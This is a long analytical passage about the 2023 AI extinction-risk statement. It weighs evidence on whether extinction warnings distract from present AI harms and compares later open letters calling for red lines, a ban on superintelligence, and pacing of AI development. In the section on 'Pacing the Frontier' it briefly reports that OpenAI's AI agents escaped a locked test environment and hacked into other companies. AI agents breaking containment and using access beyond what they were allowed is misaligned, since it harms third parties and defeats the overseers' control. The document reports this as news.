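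Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, defended the warnings on different grounds. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His rough benchmark was commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and he thought the acceptable risk should be lower still for a technology that threatened the whole species. He called Nature's dismissal "little short of reckless" because its editors could not have been nearly certain enough to set the danger aside. His argument is a good answer to anyone who wants the subject dropped, but it leaves open how much of a minister's time the subject should get. Price accepted that people with limited time and money have to choose, and he recommended that those working on short-term and long-term risks do so together.

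### What distraction would look like

Lajoie and Sridhar, writing in Noema with Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, were among the few critics who explained how the statement could draw attention from present harms. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a society tends to focus on the same few subjects. They thought that making extinction from AI a global priority could draw attention from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war as well as from other AI harms.

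People have limited attention, but the time they spend on extinction risk may not come from time they would have spent on present harms. An editor who runs a story about AI killing everyone may drop a story about football, and some readers of the AI story may go on to learn about biased algorithms. Only evidence can show whether the statement drew attention to present harms or away from them.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for such evidence. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The argument they examined is that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. They accepted that investment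 in generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the rise, and thought ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Investment could also pay for work on present harms. These are good reasons to doubt the argument, though finding no evidence of an effect is weaker than finding evidence that there was none.

If warnings about extinction distracted the public, people who heard them would worry less about bias or job losses. If they distracted governments, laws and summits would neglect those subjects. If they distracted funders, organisations that study present harms would lose money and staff to those that study catastrophe. Researchers have tested the effect on the public with experiments, but the evidence on governments and funders consists of counts and particular cases.

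### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main experiments. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online studies with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for sex and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

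Hoes and Gilardi assigned the participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

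The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. The number in brackets is the adjusted P-value, roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by luck if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would likely pass without it.

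| What participants rated | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, scale 1–5 | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, scale 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, scale 1–5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, scale 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, scale 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
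| Impact of immediate harms, scale 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people take the existential threat somewhat more seriously. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the figures for immediate harms should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people rate AI as clearly more capable of causing immediate harms, which suggests that one kind of bad news about AI can make people more wary of it in general.

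The exception is Study 2, where ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. The drop narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after correction, but would have passed easily without correction. Study 3 did not reproduce it, although it had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Calculating from the published figures, Study 3 is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a drop as large as Study 2's. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter much even if it is real. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the drop could be specific to British participants.

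The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi more carefully reported no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants in all the groups thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

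An experiment like this can't reproduce a year of news. Participants read only five headlines, and the control group had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so the studies measured the effect of slightly more exposure. The first two studies also asked participants to rank harms by impact or likelihood, but the paper's conclusion about the distraction hypothesis rests on the ratings, which don't show which harm people would want the government to deal with first. The studies also didn't survey ministers or foundation officers, and politicians can hear about nothing but superintelligence even while the public's concern about present harms stays constant.

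Search data provide rougher evidence from outside the laboratory. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, whose own sympathies were closer to the signers' side, compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for 14 other subjects: four issues, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, and ten critics and organisations concerned with present harms. After the researcher tried to account for general interest in AI, more searches for existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for "AI ethics", but with more for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The other ten subjects showed no clear association.

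The researcher admitted that the model behind these numbers was unrealistic, since other news could have changed the search volume for several terms at once. Searches for copyright also rose sharply overall after the spring of 2023, whatever effect the researcher attributed to extinction. The rise in interest in Bender is weaker support for the signers than it seems, because reporters covering the statement wanted a critic to quote, and a reader who looked her up after a story about extinction had not necessarily read about the harms she studies.

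Other evidence suggests that extinction does not grip people enough to push other worries aside. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* combined a review of research with a test of messages on 1,063 people, and found that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. It attributes the weakness of extinction as a message partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty connecting the end of the world with their own lives. If that is right, the statement was poorly suited to starting a mass movement or distracting one.

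Experts don't seem to have stopped worrying about present harms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which surveys experts over repeated rounds. Its 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities, the category closest to the fears behind the statement, got 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no subject dominated. But a single survey cannot show what the same people would have chosen if nobody had ever talked about extinction.

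No published study from 2026 seems to have repeated or overturned the Zurich experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, still calls the question contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms harder to see. The review notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle how institutions behave.

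### The policy agenda

In the United States, the first big test of this charge came five months after the statement, when President Biden issued his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had complained that talk of hypothetical harms diverted "valuable resources and legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and privacy. Bills are easy to introduce, so these are better evidence of what legislators were thinking about than of what they were prepared to do.

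The international AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that November, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction, and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that bias and misinformation were better handled through other international processes and national laws. This reasoning has some merit, since a biased welfare algorithm is mainly one country's concern, while an uncontrollable AI would be everyone's. But heads of government have little time for AI, and they spent these two days mostly on future risks. Myers West and Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected in The Atlantic that such discussions were far removed from how people use AI.

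Early in 2024 a House of Lords committee described fears that AI threatens human existence as exaggerated, and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view, but argues that neither the debate over whether AI will bring utopia or doom nor a list of immediate harms drawn up in rich countries describes what AI may do to the global South. Kenya, for instance, had suffered organised misinformation before chatbots existed.

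The laws that followed mostly added catastrophic risk to the present harms that legislators were already addressing. Most of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concerns present uses. It bans some outright, including social scoring, and sets strict duties for systems used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. During negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, but the state passed a law on companion chatbots the same autumn. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he had just signed a batch of bills on deepfakes and performers' digital likenesses. In May 2025 a federal law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

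The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later the European Commission moved to postpone the duties for hiring, lending and other high-risk uses, so the rules on present harms would take effect after those on the most powerful models. Lazar and his co-authors had warned against that sequence. But the Commission's reasons were that technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed relief from the cost, and companies would have made the same complaints even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

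Extinction risk and present harms both lost ground in 2025. If the two competed for the same place on the agenda, as the charge implies, less interest in extinction should have helped present harms. The Paris AI summit in February gave existential risk far less room than Bletchley had. President Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before, including its parts on bias and jobs. In July his administration's AI plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It kept the testing of powerful models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, on grounds of national security. Present harms lost ground because a new administration with strong views on diversity programmes had taken office.

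None of this can show which laws governments would have passed if CAIS had never published the statement. Counting laws by subject also gives little information about how well anyone enforces them, and there is no record of how legislators divided their time. The evidence rules out the strongest version of the charge, that attention to extinction stopped governments from addressing present harms, but not the possibility that rules on bias would have come sooner or been stricter without the statement.

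### Money and staff

The 2023 review of search data also covered grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the statement. The second grant was nearly four times as large per year. Ford's support for DAIR, where Baker and Gebru work, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation raised its two-year grant to AI for the People, another such group, from $200,000 to $350,000. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the current harms of AI, but did not say over how long.

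These organisations weren't losing their funding in the first months. But foundations often take most of a year to decide on a grant, so Ford's officers may have settled on the August awards before they read the statement. The review also covered only two funders and three recipients, and it would not include groups that applied and got nothing.

The signers' side had more money. Ford's two new grants came to $2.43 million, less than a quarter of the $10.6 million that Open Philanthropy had put towards CAIS and its projects in 2022 and 2023. This difference could greatly affect who gets heard. But it isn't evidence of diversion, because Open Philanthropy was spending one donor's fortune on causes he and its staff had chosen, and there is no sign that the money would otherwise have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League.

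Diversion is easier to imagine when one public budget has to cover both present harms and extinction risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute studied societal effects as well as catastrophic risks when it opened in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, to concentrate on the most serious risks. This is the closest case on record to what the critics predicted, although by then the government was talking far more about crime and national security than about extinction. British regulators could still pursue discrimination under existing law, but most regulators lacked the institute's technical staff.

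There is even less evidence about staff. Price mentions a Washington Post article of July 2023 about how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Nobody seems to have asked students who join a laboratory's safety team at 22 what they would have done otherwise. They probably won't spend their careers auditing welfare algorithms, but many of them might have gone into finance or ordinary software work instead.

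The answer may also depend on how much funding is available. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, accepted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but put more urgent harms first, especially because researchers had fewer resources. Hendrycks gave his "yes/and" answer in 2023, when governments and donors were finding new money for AI of every kind. That answer is harder to keep to when a funder has to cut one programme to save another.

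## Later statements that asked for something specific

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement, which made no specific demand, but had not signed the pause letter, which called for a halt. Two texts are too few to show that the lack of a demand made the difference, but campaigners have since published three more, each with a specific request. If such requests keep the heads of the frontier labs from signing, their names should be missing from all three.

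### An agreement on red lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It is about 180 words long and ends by urging governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. A red line here means a ban without exceptions on a use of AI or a behaviour of an AI system. The organisers' examples include handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI and building systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. They don't ask signers to endorse any of these examples, and they leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

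Someone at a lab can therefore sign without accepting any particular limit on the lab's work. Several senior people did, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Jason Clinton, who ran information security at Anthropic. None of the three chief executives signed. Hendrycks signed as an individual, while CAIS and Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops large models, signed as organisations.

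The text lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but never mentions extinction. It therefore covers much of what critics had accused CAIS of leaving out. Its signatories include Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The wider list of harms probably attracted them more than the demand did.

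Because the organisers set a deadline, anyone can check whether governments meet it. As of early October 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. The organisers' own plan was more modest than their text. They hoped that the end of 2026 would bring either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to begin them. They count six workshops in five countries and talks with diplomats from more than 20 countries as progress.

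### A prohibition in 30 words

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, launched a much shorter text on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can go ahead safely and under control, and until the public clearly supports it.

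At 30 words, this statement is the closest equivalent to the 2023 sentence with a demand added. Its preamble also follows CAIS's. Each organisation wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who held a certain view, and the institute named "potential human extinction" among its concerns.

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports more than 800 signers on the first day. Members of the public could also sign, and the site's counter later stood at 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed through the campaign group Ekō. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people who rarely agree, such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the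 signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

Few AI lab employees signed. Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six signers on Anthropic's staff, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them in the leadership. The 2023 CAIS statement had more than 100 signers from the same three companies, even though OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller then. One head of an AI developer did sign the 2025 statement, Peng Zhang of Z.ai. His signature is weak evidence against the assumption that no Chinese company would accept a ban, though a company behind the leaders has less to lose from one.

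A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, noted that Musk and Hassabis had both said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei had wished for more time. Its writer saw little difference between those remarks and support for the prohibition, and thought it "awfully convenient" for the executives to believe that coordination could never happen. But a chief executive who says he would slow down if everyone else did can carry on until they do. By signing, he would have told his staff and investors that the law should forbid what his company was trying to build.

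Some objections came from outside the labs. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* records an argument with Dean Ball, a policy writer who called the text counterproductive and silly. Ball thought nobody would enjoy signing it once it became an actual policy, because enforcing the ban would take a global authority with enormous power. He objected most to the condition for lifting the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how research would go on under a rule of "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

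Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers had been right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. CAIS had avoided this kind of dispute in 2023 because its sentence did not call for any specific measure.

The signers also interpreted the demand differently. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text he signed contains the word "prohibition". Bengio talked about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry, another signer, saw no need to pursue it.

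The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 59% had agreed with the 2023 sentence, so adding a demand seems to have lost little public support. However, the two questions differ, and the institute's poll should be treated with some caution because it was campaigning on the issue. Tegmark overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll found only that 5% supported the current, unregulated state of affairs, and the other 95% must include people with no opinion and people who want ordinary regulation.

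### Pacing the Frontier

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped to organise it.

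Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the full letter, which is about 160 words long. Its signers write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

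*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day it came out, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 at the start of August. By one rough estimate based on LinkedIn profiles, about one in ten Anthropic employees signed on the first day, compared with one in 30 at OpenAI and one in 50 at Google DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous, so they add to the total, but colleagues who are nervous about signing can't point to them by name.

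Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman and Hassabis are not among the named signers. Altman's absence is weak evidence of his opinion, because OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and wrote that the world would at some point need "to pace the rate of AI advancement". Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

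The signers' comments on the site vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought "an indefinite ban on AI development" might soon be needed. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another company, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. CAIS had a similar reason for publishing its sentence.

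The letter does not use the word "extinction". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, went through it clause by clause. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like the recent hacking, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and approved, because a blunter letter would have had fewer important signers.

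### The four texts side by side

The last column covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The names in the fifth column are examples, since many of the 2023 signers are less well known.

| Text | Length | Demand | Signers | 2023 signers who signed again | Lab heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | 22 words | None | More than 350 at launch, nearly 700 by October 2024 | – | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
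| Red lines, September 2025 | About 180 words | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hendrycks, Zaremba, Goodfellow, Yi Zeng | None |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | More than 800 at launch, later 71,390 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Tristan Harris | None |
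| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | About 160 words | US support for developing tools to control the pace | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by early August | Amodei, Sutskever, Schulman, Zaremba, Jared Kaplan, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song | Amodei |

### What kept the lab heads away

The simple version of the prediction fails, because Amodei signed a letter that made a demand and OpenAI endorsed it. The record fits better with the idea that willingness to sign depends on how much the signer would have to give up. Almost nobody at the labs signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which would have stopped the work the labs say they exist to do. A few senior people signed a call for bans that were still to be chosen. More than 1,000 employees and one chief executive signed a request for the US government to help develop tools, which obliges no company to do anything.

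Lab heads do make demands in their own names. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes two from July 2026. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would test models before release. Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips. Altman had proposed his international agency a week before he signed the 2023 statement. So all three are willing to make specific demands, but their demands differ, and any text they can all sign has to leave those out. This supports Hendrycks' explanation of why he kept the sentence short.

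Among these texts, none of the three has signed one that both mentions extinction and makes a demand. The CAIS statement mentions extinction but makes no demand, while the employees' text makes a demand but does not mention extinction. The Future of Life Institute's text does both, but the labs did not sign it.

The comparison can't support much more than this, because the texts also differ in other ways. The institute had organised the pause letter, which the lab heads had already rejected, and an executive might have declined anything it sent him or disliked appearing beside Bannon. Only employees of AI companies could sign the July letter, so Hinton's and Bengio's absence from it is not evidence of their views. None of the organisers seems to have published whom they asked and who refused. The three chief executives also watch each other closely, so their decisions are hardly independent.

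The dates matter most. When the heads of the labs signed in May 2023, few laws were close to passing and signing carried little risk. By October 2025 OpenAI had spent much of the year trying to limit state rules, and Altman might have refused to sign even the 2023 sentence if CAIS had brought it to him again. In July 2026, a week after the hacking became public, he might have signed almost any mild statement. Mowshowitz suggested in 2025 that somebody ask the original signers to reaffirm the sentence. That would be a better test, since the wording would stay the same while the circumstances changed, but nobody seems to have tried it.

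### Five signers since 2023

Hinton's position has changed the most clearly. In 2023 he thought a halt was unrealistic because China would not stop, and two years later he signed a call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The two views are compatible, since both texts he signed in 2025 call for rules that would bind everyone, including China. He may also have come to think the danger is closer.

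Bengio's position changed less, because he had also signed the pause letter. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and he led the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. His comments on the superintelligence statement suggest that he wants to work out how to build superintelligence safely before anyone builds it, and would not rule it out for ever.

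Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adjust. He called the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. These remarks contrast sharply with his 2023 complaint that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, though he was also describing a failure inside his own company.

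Amodei went further on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived, whereas the 2023 sentence contained no commitment they could check. A slowdown is harder and depends on agreements that did not exist when Amodei wrote the essay.

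State politicians had also been asking for such agreements. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to work together and wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In July the employees had asked the federal government for help because no company could slow down alone. Although the state lawmakers had already passed their own laws, they wanted the companies to act together without waiting for the federal government.

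Krueger, who started the statement, now wants an international halt to AI development and has written that the world did not listen in 2023. Amodei, whose name also remains on the statement, proposes in his essay only to control the speed of development.

### The sentence in September 2026

The 2023 sentence played only a small part when Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. He and the colleagues who backed him, Hubinger and Marks, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Within about six weeks, all three were publicly saying what the letter had left out, which supports Soares's suspicion about how some signers had understood it.

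Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported the support Coxon received without mentioning the 2023 statement. Hinton is the first signatory of that statement, but the story cited his estimate of the odds instead. Hubinger's odds got the most attention elsewhere. One short item can't represent all the coverage, but a journalist looking for news would naturally prefer a number or a resignation to a sentence that most of the field had known for three years. People who follow the subject still use the sentence as a reference point. CAIS presented the superintelligence statement as building on its own, and Mowshowitz judged later letters against the 2023 statement.

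Newer warnings also don't always match what the 2023 signers agreed to. The other person Semafor cited was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit arm. "Most people could die," he warned. That is more urgent than the 2023 statement but, strictly speaking, falls short of extinction.
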